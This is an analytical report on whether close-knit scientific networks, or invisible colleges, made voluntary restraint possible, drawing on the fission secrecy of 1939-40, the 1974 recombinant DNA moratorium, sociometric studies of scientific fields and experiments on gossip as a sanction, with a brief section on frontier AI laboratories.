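# Invisible colleges and elite networks as the social basis of scientific restraint

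## The claim that close-knit networks make restraint possible

On a few occasions, researchers have withheld a result or stopped a line of experiments because they feared where it could lead, though no law compelled them to. One explanation is that the people who mattered were few, knew one another, and cared what the others thought. Sociologists of science call such a circle an invisible college, an informal network of researchers at the centre of their field who work on one problem and exchange results before publication. Discussions of this explanation rely mostly on two episodes from the twentieth century.

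Scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, at the end of 1938. In the spring of 1939 a handful of physicists in the United States asked colleagues there and in Europe to stop publishing on the subject because the work might lead to a bomb. The attempt collapsed within weeks. But by the middle of 1940, more than a year before their country entered the war, American physicists were withholding their sensitive papers on fission. The historian Weart (1976) found in *Scientists with a secret* that the government had no part in this.

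In July 1974 eleven researchers, writing in *Science* for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined in a laboratory from different sources. The halt lasted until an international meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where most participants favoured resuming the work under safety rules. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

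### Restraint, withholding and moratorium

Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defines technological restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. His examples are mostly choices by governments, such as abandoned nuclear weapons programmes and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. The fission and DNA cases call for a narrower definition, in which restraint is a decision by researchers not to do, or not to publish, work that they could. A laboratory that lacks the means for an experiment shows no restraint in leaving it alone. Observers easily confuse restraint with inability in retrospect, and Maas points out that people often assume an abandoned technology would never have worked.

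Researchers can do the work and withhold the result from publication, or a moratorium can stop the work itself. A moratorium is a declared and usually temporary halt to a specific kind of experiment. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, consider it essential that a moratorium is provisional, and say that its designers must decide its scope, who adopts it, whom it binds, and what will end it.

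*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) is a letter in which the signatories committed to halting two types of experiment and invited scientists around the world to join them. The first type was building new plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome) that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. The halt was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. It did not cover experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, which the letter asked scientists only to weigh carefully.

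Withholding findings is more fragile than a moratorium on experiments. A single publication ends the secrecy for everyone, because published facts cannot be taken back. If one laboratory breaks a moratorium, its experiment may be hazardous, but the other laboratories can continue to wait.

Restraint is voluntary when the researchers who accept it are free to end it. According to a University of Nottingham blog post, British insurers promised not to use genetic test results and could revoke that promise at any time, whereas Israel's moratorium on human reproductive cloning is law. Researchers have no such freedom under state secrecy, because a government decides what is secret and punishes disclosure. American nuclear physics came under state secrecy during the war. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, published in Physics Today, quotes the physicist Gaylord Harnwell as writing that free research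 in his field "ceased abruptly in 1941".

Under regulation, an authority lets the work go on but enforces conditions on it. By 1970, American scientists already worked under mandatory safety standards if they used radioactive materials, tumour viruses or human subjects (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Some arrangements fall between regulation and voluntary restraint. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, replaced the DNA moratorium with guidelines, which it chose not to issue as binding regulations. Most private biotechnology firms followed them anyway. Herzog and Parson attribute this to the firms' wish to look prudent and to avoid the stricter bills then before Congress, so the firms' restraint was not purely voluntary.

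### The argument and its five conditions

Set out as an argument, the claim about networks says that researchers can restrain themselves without a law when five conditions hold together:

1. The people able to do the work are few and know one another (acquaintance).
2. A breach becomes known to them (visibility).
3. The loss of standing outweighs the gain from the breach (sanction).
4. Some members' word carries to the rest (authority).
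5. Members agree that the danger is real (agreement).

If the claim is right, restraint should fail, or should need outside force, wherever one of these is missing.

An agreement is more likely to hold when it covers few laboratories. If each laboratory independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, five laboratories will all keep it about 77 per cent of the time, and fifty about 8 per cent of the time. But the members also have to know how few they are, because a researcher who imagines fifty rivals will see little point in holding back, even if there is only one. In early 1939 only two groups, one in Paris and one in New York, were running the kind of experiment that could show whether fission releases spare neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Weart found that both groups believed physicists everywhere were hard at work on it.

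When scientists agree to withhold results, a breach is easy to see because it is itself a publication. A moratorium on experiments is harder to monitor, because an experiment can be done in private and colleagues learn of it only through talk, the eventual paper, or some trace such as an order for materials. One such trace alarmed Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who chaired the 1974 committee. TIME's *Doomsday* relates that some of the scientists requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up two years before. For the same reason, it is hard to verify the claim that everyone observed the moratorium. Herzog and Parson repeat this claim, citing recollections by Berg and by Maxine Singer, who helped to organise the Asilomar meeting. Berg and Singer were well placed to hear of a breach, but they could have missed a quiet one.

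The condition on sanctions combines with the one on visibility. Let *p* be the chance that peers learn of a breach, *L* the cost to the offender of the standing lost, and *G* the gain from going ahead. A researcher who considers only self-interest keeps to the agreement when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

With an even chance of being caught, then, the loss has to be worth more than twice the gain. The gain is often priority, the recognition for reporting a discovery first. The loss comes from informal sanctions, which peers impose without a formal rule, such as gossip, refusal to collaborate or an end to invitations. Herzog and Parson observe that a group that binds itself often has only moral pressure to enforce its decision. It is difficult to tell how strong that pressure was in the two standard cases. When two Berkeley physicists published a revealing result in June 1940, colleagues as far away as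 Britain protested, but Weart mentions no penalty for either man. He thinks the two physicists had not seen the connection with fission.

Authority matters because researchers who agree to hold back have to trust that the others will too, and a well-known name makes that easier to believe. The signatories of the DNA letter included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and several of the people whose experiments had opened the field. They had the most to gain from carrying on, which made their promise to stop more credible. A leading figure can also make an agreement fail. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes the failure of 1939 to a refusal by Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France.

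The last condition, agreement on the danger, fits the record least well. According to Badash (1986), the idea that fission had brought an enormously destructive bomb closer was common knowledge in 1939. Yet Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr, two of the most respected physicists alive, doubted that such a bomb would work, so physicists knew of the possibility without agreeing on the danger. In the DNA case, the letter itself referred to "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and some researchers disputed that the hazards justified a halt. By Herzog and Parson's account, these researchers complied anyway. Either the other conditions can make up for considerable disagreement, or restraint requires agreement only that the danger is plausible enough to be worth checking before anyone goes further.

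Agreement of this kind has limits. Herzog and Parson, who compare twelve moratoria from diplomacy and science, conjecture that insiders never support a moratorium meant to stop an activity that others consider morally wrong rather than risky. A close circle may also fail to notice a hazard. Norman Zinder, who signed the 1974 letter, recalled a year later that most early workers on recombinant DNA had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. According to Peterson, microbiologists, who had different training, heard of the planned experiments and raised the alarm. The warning thus depended on ties outside the group, which descriptions of the network as a tight circle of friends tend to leave out.

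### The rival explanation

A sceptic can accept all the facts of both cases and still deny that personal ties explain the restraint. On this view, war, funders, editors or scarce equipment caused it, and the network was only a means of communication.

War is the obvious candidate to explain why scientists withheld papers on fission. Once fighting began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld them, while in the United States, the Soviet Union and other neutral countries, Weart writes, publication went on almost unimpeded. This split between belligerents and neutrals cut across friendships. A NIST history of the National Bureau of Standards dates effective control over American journals to after Hitler's invasion of Denmark and Norway in the spring of 1940. There was soon little left to control, because war work absorbed so many physicists that, Smyth reports,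 the flow of papers for review dwindled almost to nothing. TIME noted that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of new research that was not secret.

Editors could produce the same result with little voluntary restraint from physicists. Nearly every important physics paper in the United States went through the *Physical Review*, and from 1940 the journals sent doubtful papers on fission to a committee before printing them. A physicist who cared nothing for colleagues' opinions would still have had trouble publishing such a paper.

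A sceptic could attribute the restraint in recombinant DNA research to funding rather than close ties. The NIH paid for the great majority of the research and, as the National Library of Medicine acknowledges, could enforce its guidelines by withholding support. This explains the years after 1976 better than the halt of 1974, which began before there were guidelines to enforce. It does weaken a common argument that scientists can regulate themselves. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, cite the first NIH guidelines as evidence that effective self-regulation is feasible, but guidelines backed by a funder cannot show what scientists would do because of their ties alone. Fear of outside control may have influenced scientists earlier. Herzog and Parson think that researchers clearly had an interest in managing the risks themselves before others imposed clumsier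 rules, though they also credit the researchers with real caution.

Scarcity is harder to separate from acquaintance as an explanation for restraint. In 1972 Andrew Lewis, a scientist at a federal institute for infectious disease research, had made hybrids of a monkey virus and a human one, and wanted to send samples only to laboratories able to handle them safely. Whoever holds the stock of a material can stop other people's experiments without relying on their honour. But scarce materials and expensive apparatus are also part of the reason fields are small and their members know one another, so it is hard to tell from the two cases whether scarcity or acquaintance made restraint possible.

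The best argument for the importance of networks is that outside pressure gave scientists a motive for restraint but did not organise them. In April 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard pressed the government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves. That left them to write to the editors and persuade the doubters. Gregory Breit did this. He had known Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner for years, and long conversations with them had made him take secrecy seriously. This makes a fair case that personal ties mattered in 1940, but they were not sufficient, because much the same people had tried in 1939, in peacetime, and failed. War cannot explain the DNA moratorium, so a sceptic about networks has to explain that case by pressure from funders and the threat of legislation.

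### Machine learning

The question now arises for machine learning because some researchers fear that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe, and only a few companies, the frontier AI laboratories, train the most capable models. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy was already urging the world to give up technologies that were too dangerous, with artificial intelligence among his worries. Maas wrote in 2022 that proposals to halt advanced AI had received little attention, since people expected competition to defeat any developer who held back alone and expected a global ban to be very hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce. An understanding among a small number of people who know one another seems to offer an alternative to a treaty, if the five conditions hold for them. Maas gives reasons to doubt this. When a single state or firm gave up a technology in the past, it helped that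 development was long and produced nothing profitable before the finished product, that one institution firmly controlled the work, or that the public disliked the technology. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. Profit during development matters for the condition about sanctions, because a physicist who published first in 1939 stood to win mainly credit and support for further research, whereas a company that trains a stronger model can sell it.

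## What an invisible college is and how researchers have tested the idea

Sociologists have studied acquaintance more than the other four conditions. From the early 1960s they tried to find out whether the scientists at the front of a field form a circle, how many belong to it and who they are. They wanted to explain how science grows, and some of their findings are poorly suited to explaining restraint.

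### The name and its meaning

The chemist Robert Boyle, in letters of 1646 and 1647, used the term "invisible college" for a group of men with whom he discussed natural philosophy. Historians disagree about who they were. Later writers considered the group a forerunner of the Royal Society, which dates from 1660, and the name is still used for scholars who keep in touch without an institution to bring them together.

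Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, gave the term "invisible college" its modern sense in lectures he delivered in 1962 and published the next year as *Little Science, Big Science*. He estimated that personal contact can hold together a group of at most about a hundred colleagues. *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985) quotes a passage in which he argued that when a country had no more scientists than that, they could all belong to one body such as the Royal Society. Later they could split into specialist societies of the same size, until even the smallest branches of science outgrew the limit. Price thought that the leading people in a branch then formed an unofficial group of manageable size within it.

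Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, reproduces Price's account of how such a group works. Members send one another preprints (papers not yet in print) and drafts of work in progress. They get invited to centres where several other members work, stay briefly and move on to the next, so that within a few years "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else". They are loyal to the group rather than to the institution that pays them. This is demanding, because a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In a group of a hundred, each of the 4,950 pairs would have to spend time in the same place.

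The American sociologist Diana Crane, whose 1972 book *Invisible Colleges* did most to spread the idea, defined the term less strictly, as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area". Under her definition, the members need not all have met. This report uses the term in a sense closer to Price's, for groups whose members know one another.

An invisible college resembles a discipline or a research team, but the three differ in how far they could restrain their members. A discipline such as biochemistry has departments, degrees and journals, and thousands of members who will never meet. A research team works in one laboratory under a head who can tell a member to drop an experiment, whereas nobody in an invisible college can give that order to a colleague at another university.

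Crane also distinguished the invisible college from the school. In Harvey's account of her view, a school's disciples accept their leader's ideas uncritically, resist outside influence and may found their own journal, which lets them avoid referees from other areas. She thought the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner had some of these traits. The leaders of an invisible college, by contrast, bring in ideas from neighbouring fields.

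A scientific elite consists of the people with the most prestige, such as prizewinners and members of academies, whatever their field. An eminent astronomer and an eminent chemist both belong to it, even if they have never exchanged a draft. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA drew on both an invisible college and the scientific elite.

Chubin preferred to speak of research circles, and he adopted the sociologist Bystryn's description of them. These circles have no clear boundaries, no formal leadership and no "instituted structures or norms", and their members can influence one another without meeting. If that is right, an invisible college has no ready-made procedure for stopping anything, and its members have to improvise one, as the DNA researchers did when they published a letter and called a meeting.

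### Counting who knows whom

Price brought together a few young researchers, including Crane, for a small conference in his office at Yale. Crane (1989) recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* that their first studies were meant to find out whether scientists in one area formed social groups in some meaningful sense or simply read one another's papers without any personal contact.

In *Collaboration in an Invisible College* (1966), Price and Donald Beaver tried to test the idea on a group whose exchanges had been recorded. In the 1960s, the National Institutes of Health copied and mailed unpublished papers to biomedical researchers who had signed up by subject. Price and Beaver studied the group for oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells store energy from food, and worked out who had written papers with whom. They found a small core of very active researchers with many collaborators,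 and a much larger number of people who appeared briefly as co-authors. But anyone could ask to join the mailing list, so its members had less in common than those of the circles Price had described three years earlier. The study also gives better evidence of who wrote papers together than of who talked to each other.

Crane's first subjects were rural sociologists who studied how farmers take up new methods. She sent them questionnaires about who had influenced their work and entered the answers in a table, *A*, with a row for each person who chose and a column for each person chosen. The entry for *i* and *j* is 1 if person *i* named person *j* and 0 otherwise. Multiplying *A* by itself gives a second table, in which the entry for *i* and *j* is the number of people whom *i* named and who in turn named *j*. For example, if Ann named Ben and Ben named Carla, but Ann did not name Carla, the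 link from Ann to Carla appears in *A* × *A* but not in *A*. Further multiplication gives the number of chains of three steps, four steps and so on.

Crane then sorted the scientists by how much they had published on the subject and whether they were still working on it. The blog post *Diana Crane* (2011) gives the numbers in her 1969 article:

| Group | Papers in the area | Still active in it | Number |
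|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | more than 10 | yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | fewer than 4 | yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | no | 9 |
| Transients | fewer than 4 | no | 86 |

The high producers were closely tied to one another. People in the other groups named them so often that they were at the centre of the whole network, and they had also supervised the theses of many of the rest. Yet the area was far from closed, since the scientists named outsiders about as often as insiders, in a ratio of 51 to 49. The choices of outsiders were scattered, however, and only one outsider was named more than ten times, so no group of outsiders could rival the influence of the eight at the centre.

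For her book, Crane added a second field and used citations as well as questionnaires. Harvey reports that Crane covered 102 mathematicians and 221 rural sociologists. (The groups in the table add up to 147, probably because some of the 221 did not reply.) She again found that a small share of the researchers produced a large share of the papers and innovations. People within each inner network had strong ties to one another and weaker ties to other fields.

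These results support the idea that a field has a centre much better than the idea that everyone in it knows everyone else. Crane compared the structure she found to a social circle, in which each member knows only a few of the others. Much of the connectedness in her data is indirect, like Ann's link to Carla. A warning could travel along such a chain, but Ann has no particular reason to care what Carla thinks of her, and the claim about restraint depends on people caring what others in the field think of them.

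Crane knew that her measures were rough. In a passage quoted in *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), she conceded that scientists forget some of their contacts and may be inclined to report the prestigious ones. That bias would make the centre look more central than it was. In 1989 she described her model as "highly speculative" and her data as very limited, and noted that the field studies had been done at a single point in time although the model dealt with change. She also thought that later work had mostly supported the model.

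One of her own studies does follow a field through time. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) reports her analysis of every publication over 25 years in one research area of sociology. About a third of the innovations came at an early stage, when only 5 per cent of the eventual authors had published anything in the area. If other fields develop in the same way, the fewest people would have to agree on restraint at the start, which is also when they know least about whether the danger is real.

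### The phage group and its treaty

The best-known invisible college in biology formed around Max Delbrück, a German physicist turned biologist. He wanted to know how living things reproduce and considered even the fruit fly too complex, so he chose bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria and multiply very rapidly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, his founding of the phage group with Salvador Luria in the early 1940s was a critical point in the rise of molecular biology. After the war, an international network of researchers grew up around a few centres. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* lists several, including Cold Spring Harbor, near New York, which held a phage course every year, and Delbrück's group at the California Institute of Technology.

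The sociologist Nicholas Mullins, who had been at Price's conference, studied this group in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972). He looked for four kinds of tie: serious discussion of current research, joint authorship, the training of a student, and work in the same laboratory. Harvey sets out the four-stage model that Mullins derived from how these ties accumulated. In the first stage, a few scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way but may not be in touch. In the second, pairs and threes begin to talk regularly and recruit one another. In the third, they become aware of themselves as a group, gather students at one or a few institutions and acquire a name. In the fourth, the students succeed in their own right and disperse, and the group becomes a specialty with regular training and posts but loses its community spirit.

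Mullins's model suggests that acquaintance could support restraint only for a limited period. In the second stage people hardly realise that they belong to a network, so nobody can speak for it. By the fourth, members know only some of the others' work. Mullins thought that a successful group makes an explicit agreement within this period, towards the end of the second stage, on the style and content of the work to be done. He generalised from one successful group, with a few unsystematic illustrations from elsewhere, so his sequence of stages is plausible but not a law.

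In 1944 the phage group made an agreement of this kind, which became known as the phage treaty. Until then laboratories had mostly used phages they had isolated themselves, on bacteria they had chosen, so they could not tell whether their results conflicted or merely described different viruses. Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, numbered T1 to T7, which all grow on one strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and to work under standard conditions. The treaty was an informal agreement meant to make results comparable, and nobody thought the other phages were dangerous.

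In one respect the treaty resembles restraint, because researchers gave up experiments that they could have done. What held them to it, however, was mostly their own advantage. Suppose that a researcher gains *c* from each colleague whose results can be set beside his or her own, that *k* colleagues keep to the agreed phages, and that some other phage would be more interesting by an amount *b*. The researcher does better by keeping to the treaty when

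*k* × *c* > *b*.

Each new adherent raises *k* and gives the group's members more reason to stay. Delbrück's standing must have helped at the beginning, when *k* was small, and the course at Cold Spring Harbor then trained newcomers in the group's methods. After that, a researcher who switched to another virus mainly lost an audience for their work.

With an agreement to hold back dangerous work, by contrast, the more rivals comply, the more likely it is that someone who breaks the agreement will get the result first. The gain from a breach, *G* in the earlier inequality *p* × *L* > *G*, therefore rises as others comply, so the agreement needs sanctions, which the phage treaty could largely do without.

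The two kinds of agreement also differ in what happens when a single laboratory stays outside them. The seven phages all destroy the bacterium they infect, but other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium and its descendants. Around 1950, André Lwoff and his colleagues in Paris explained how, using a different bacterium and its phage. The treaty had steered its members away from this important discovery, and biology gained because someone outside it made the discovery. Under a moratorium on a hazardous experiment, one laboratory outside the agreement would be enough to cause the harm the moratorium was meant to prevent.

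The phage group therefore shows that a small circle can agree on common rules without any authority to impose them. It is weak evidence that the same circle could have kept an agreement that required its members to give something up. Such ties can still outlast their original purpose. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, had been Luria's doctoral student.

### What counted ties leave out

While Crane surveyed fields from the outside, the British sociologist Harry Collins visited laboratories to see what passed between them. He studied the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one early in 1968, and the design stayed classified for two years. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length, and later visited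 the five North American laboratories that the technique had come from.

He found the seven by asking at each laboratory who else was working on the laser. To check that he had missed nobody, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. The questionnaire turned up three of the seven, the grant applications four, and the citation search only one, partly because citations lag behind new work. Mapping the group from its publications would still have missed nearly all of it.

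Collins's main finding was that no one he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The early articles served to claim the discovery and left out what a builder would need. Even scientists who wanted to help sometimes could not, because they did not know which features of their own device mattered. One laboratory was given equations for the electrodes' exact curves and failed to machine them, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. The skill spread through visits, telephone calls and job changes, and only from laboratories that already had a working laser. Collins calls such knowledge tacit, meaning that those who have it cannot fully put it into words. A questionnaire about influence will miss much of it, because people do not notice where they picked it up.

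He also found that the laboratories knew less about each other than the idea of a college would suggest. In eight of the 21 possible pairs among the seven laboratories, the two had not heard of each other's work on the laser. All the others knew of one laboratory, a government defence establishment that Collins called Grimbledon. Among the other six, only seven of the 15 pairs had heard of each other. When Collins told the laboratories who the others were, they arranged no new contacts.

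Rivalry explains most of this. Scientists at nearly every laboratory told him that anyone could come and look round, but hosts showed visitors only part of the apparatus, or answered questions without volunteering anything, so a visitor who did not know what to ask learned little. One scientist said that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Grimbledon shared freely because it was too far ahead of the universities to fear them as rivals.

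Collins made two criticisms of the surveys, both of which follow from this study. First, a map of ties depends on the question used to produce it. Susan Crawford, another researcher at Price's conference, studied sleep researchers and counted a tie wherever someone reported at least three contacts in the past year. Collins asked what would have happened with a threshold of two or four, since adding or removing a single link can join two cliques or split one. Second, the ties people remember may not be the important ones. He cited Mark Granovetter's argument that weak ties matter most for carrying ideas between groups, because strong ties tend to lead back into the same circle. The microbiologists' alarm over recombinant DNA fits that argument.

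Other critics doubted Crane's interpretation of her maps. Warren Hagstrom, in a review that Chubin quotes, called her theory too simple. She had argued that a field with an invisible college grows along a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. Hagstrom replied that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs just as well. He also complained that she had written almost nothing about the ideas or personalities in the fields she studied. Personalities matter here because the outcome in 1939 depended partly on the character and position of a few physicists. Chubin added that membership of a specialty, as defined from outside by whoever does the counting, may be only a fiction of the observer.

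Harvey raises the most damaging objection to the claim about restraint. Crane held that invisible colleges set norms for research, citation and how members treat one another, but according to Harvey, she and Price ignored how those norms are enforced or take effect. A survey of who influenced whom can show that a group exists through which disapproval might spread, but not whether anyone ever disapproved or changed what they did as a result.

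Zuccala (2006), in *Modeling the invisible college*, reviews the competing uses of the term and proposes a new definition in the hope of a consensus. Some writers had treated the invisible college as a structure, meaning a pattern of links, and others as a social process of people talking and working together. Zuccala argues that both views are essential and can be reconciled. Both matter for studying restraint, because researchers can use the links to see whom a warning could reach, but must study the process to see whether people heed it.

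### How far acquaintance reaches

The claim about restraint requires that the people *able to do the work* are few and know one another. It makes a large difference whether that group is Crane's eight high producers or all 147 scientists. If each scientist again has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, all eight would keep it about 66 per cent of the time, and all 147 about once in 1,900 times. The assumption of independence is too pessimistic, since many of the minor figures had trained under the major ones and might follow their lead, though Crane did not study whether they would.

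Collins's study of laser builders suggests why the number of people who can do a new kind of work may stay small for a while. When a technique depends on tacit skill, a newcomer has to learn it from someone who already has it, and that person then knows who the newcomer is. Eleven of the twelve transfers that Collins traced relied on a connection beyond the laser, such as earlier exchanges of information, a shared employer or a common acquaintance. One began because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory. A group that agreed not to teach a dangerous technique could slow its spread considerably, even after the first papers were published.

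This protection applies to skills but not to facts, such as whether fission releases spare neutrons, which the fission physicists wanted to keep quiet in 1939. It also weakens over time. By the time Collins published, two Canadian firms were manufacturing the laser, and a recent article had given builders scale drawings and the manufacturers' part numbers.

Collins's interviews give further reason to doubt that colleagues would notice a breach. Physicists were able to hide the details of a harmless laser from friendly visitors, so a biologist could presumably hide a forbidden experiment.

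None of these researchers measured restraint. Crane recorded influence, Price and Beaver joint authorship, Mullins the growth of a specialty, and Collins the transfer of a skill. Collins came closest, because the scientists he studied did withhold information, but each laboratory did so alone and for its own advantage. To test whether acquaintance restrains scientists, a study would have to compare closely and loosely connected fields that faced similar dangers, and record who held back in each. The surveys contain no such comparison, so the evidence has to come from the historical cases and from research on how scientists punish one another.

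## How gossip and reputation enforce unwritten rules among scientists

Scientists who disapprove of a colleague at another university must rely mostly on informal sanctions. Sociologists and economists have tried to explain when these sanctions change behaviour, and some have measured what happens to scientists whose reputations are damaged.

### Why it matters that contacts know each other

The standard theory comes from the American sociologist James Coleman. Social capital is the resources people draw from their relationships, and his *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988) examined three forms of it: obligations, channels of information, and norms. He argued that people can maintain obligations and norms more easily when more of their contacts are also in contact with one another, which is called network closure.

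Suppose that Alice, a biologist, exchanges drafts and materials with Bruno and with Chen, and that she runs an experiment all three had agreed not to do. If Bruno and Chen have never met, Bruno may find out without Chen hearing of it. Breaking with Alice would lose Bruno her help but do little to punish her, since she would still have Chen's. He will probably let the matter drop, and Alice can count on that.

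If Bruno and Chen know each other, Bruno can tell Chen what happened. They can agree to break with Alice together, so that she loses both contacts and each man knows he is not acting alone. Bruno can also think less of Chen if Chen treats Alice as before. This pressure matters because each would rather leave the unpleasant work of punishing her to the other.

One measure of closure is the share of all possible pairs among a researcher's contacts who are in touch with each other. Twenty contacts form 190 pairs, but as few as 19 well-placed links would let news reach all twenty. A joint withdrawal takes more, because each person has to know that the others have heard and intend to act.

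### When a breach pays

Let each of a researcher's *k* contacts be worth *v* to her, and let *p* be the chance that a given contact hears of a breach and withdraws. She then expects to lose *p* × *k* × *v*, so a breach that brings a gain of *G* pays when

*G* > *p* × *k* × *v*.

This inequality splits the loss of standing, *L* in the earlier version, by relationship. The numbers in the table are invented and only show how the decision changes with the circumstances.

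| Situation | *G* | *p* | *k* | *v* | Expected loss | Does a breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed network | 10 | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 18 | No |
| Open network | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Closed network, half the contacts indifferent | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| Closed network, five years of career left | 10 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.41 | 7.4 | Yes |
| Closed network, much larger prize | 30 | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 18 | Yes |

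Closure raises *p*. Suppose that each contact has a 0.2 chance of discovering the breach independently, and tells friends about it. Someone with *n* friends among the other contacts then hears of it, directly or from a friend, with probability 1 − 0.8^(*n*+1). That probability is 0.2 with no such friends, 0.59 with three and 0.89 with nine. With a gain of 10 and twenty contacts worth 1 each, restraint requires *p* to be above 0.5, so three friends each would be enough if everyone who heard also withdrew. A network can therefore deter a breach even if it is far from completely closed.

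Some contacts may not care about the rule, because they work outside the field and have no part in its agreements. The rural sociologists Crane studied named people outside their field about as often as people inside it.

The value of a contact lies mostly in future help. If each contact brings a benefit of 0.1 a year, and the researcher values each year's benefit at 90 per cent of the previous year's, a contact is worth 1 over an endless career but only 0.41 over five remaining years. The economist Paul David, who uses the same reasoning about the future in his models of scientific networks, cites the "folk theorem" of game theory in *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure in Scientific Research Networks* (2012). Under this theorem, people who deal with each other indefinitely, and who care enough about the future, can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as they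 could make themselves alone. A scientist about to retire or change fields does not meet these conditions. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem establishes only that restraint is possible, and the same people could equally well settle on no restraint.

Finally, if a single prize is worth more to a scientist than all their contacts, the threat of losing those contacts will not deter them from breaking a rule, even when they are certain to be caught. Being first can bring jobs, money and new contacts, who may replace the colleagues who cut ties.

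### What it costs to punish

The inequality leaves out what people give up to punish someone. Krugljakov and Strobel (2012), in *Social Closure and Social Norms*, tested Coleman's theory in a laboratory game in which groups of three stayed together for twenty rounds. Each player began a round with 50 tokens. Player A could take up to 20 more, and each of the other two lost as much as A gained. These two could then each spend up to 15 tokens to reduce A's total by the same amount. To cancel a gain of 20, they had to spend 20 between them, on top of the 20 each had already lost.

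In the closed version of the game, the two victims could talk to each other before deciding whether to punish. About a fifth of their chat concerned coordination, compared with one per cent in the open version, and they did coordinate better. Yet they punished little, and less as the game went on. Player A took more on average in the closed version, the reverse of what Coleman's theory predicts. A game for tokens is a crude model of a scientific career, but the result gives reason to doubt that people who can talk freely will accept a loss to punish someone.

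Gossiping takes less sacrifice than giving up tokens. Feinberg, Cheng and Willer (2012), in *Gossip as an effective and low-cost form of punishment*, argue that people who see someone break a rule get upset and want to talk about it, so they need little other incentive to spread the news. In an experiment reported in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014), participants could contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group or keep their money and profit from what the others gave. They could also tell a player's future partners how that player had behaved, and those partners could exclude the player.

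The participants readily passed on this information. Those who received it chose to interact with cooperative players and excluded selfish ones, so people could contribute with less fear of being exploited. Selfish players who had been excluded cooperated more afterwards. In Stanford News (2014), Feinberg concluded that groups that allow gossip sustain cooperation and deter selfishness better than those that don't.

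What the punishers stood to gain may explain why the two experiments had different results. Excluding a selfish player protected the people who did it, whereas spending tokens to punish player A only made the punishers poorer. Scientists who shun a colleague for running a forbidden experiment are more like player A's victims, because the colleague may be honest, generous and very good at the work, and may now have results that everybody in the field would like to discuss.

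### Gossip about scientists

Vaidyanathan, Khalsa and Ecklund (2016), in *Gossip as Social Control*, drew on interviews with 251 physicists and biologists from elite and non-elite universities and research institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They focused more on everyday misconduct than on outright fraud. Times Higher Education's *Academic gossip network 'fails to punish senior scientists'* (2016) gives examples such as misusing research funds, claiming unearned authorship, and publishing sloppy work to beat more careful rivals. The scientists were often unwilling or unable to take formal action over such conduct. They warned colleagues privately instead, and many were confident that a tarnished reputation would keep offenders in check.

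Some of their stories support this confidence, such as those of supervisors who had warned other institutions against hiring postdoctoral researchers whose work they considered "dodgy". But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that gossip did much less when its target outranked the people gossiping. A biology professor at an Indian university was notorious for abusing his students and threw sandals at them. Former students put up posters on campus warning others about his laboratory, but new students kept applying. Some suspected the posters were a trick to keep competitors away. A lecturer in theoretical physics in Britain said that well-known people with a reputation for sloppy work still published in prominent journals, even though their peers gave the work little weight.

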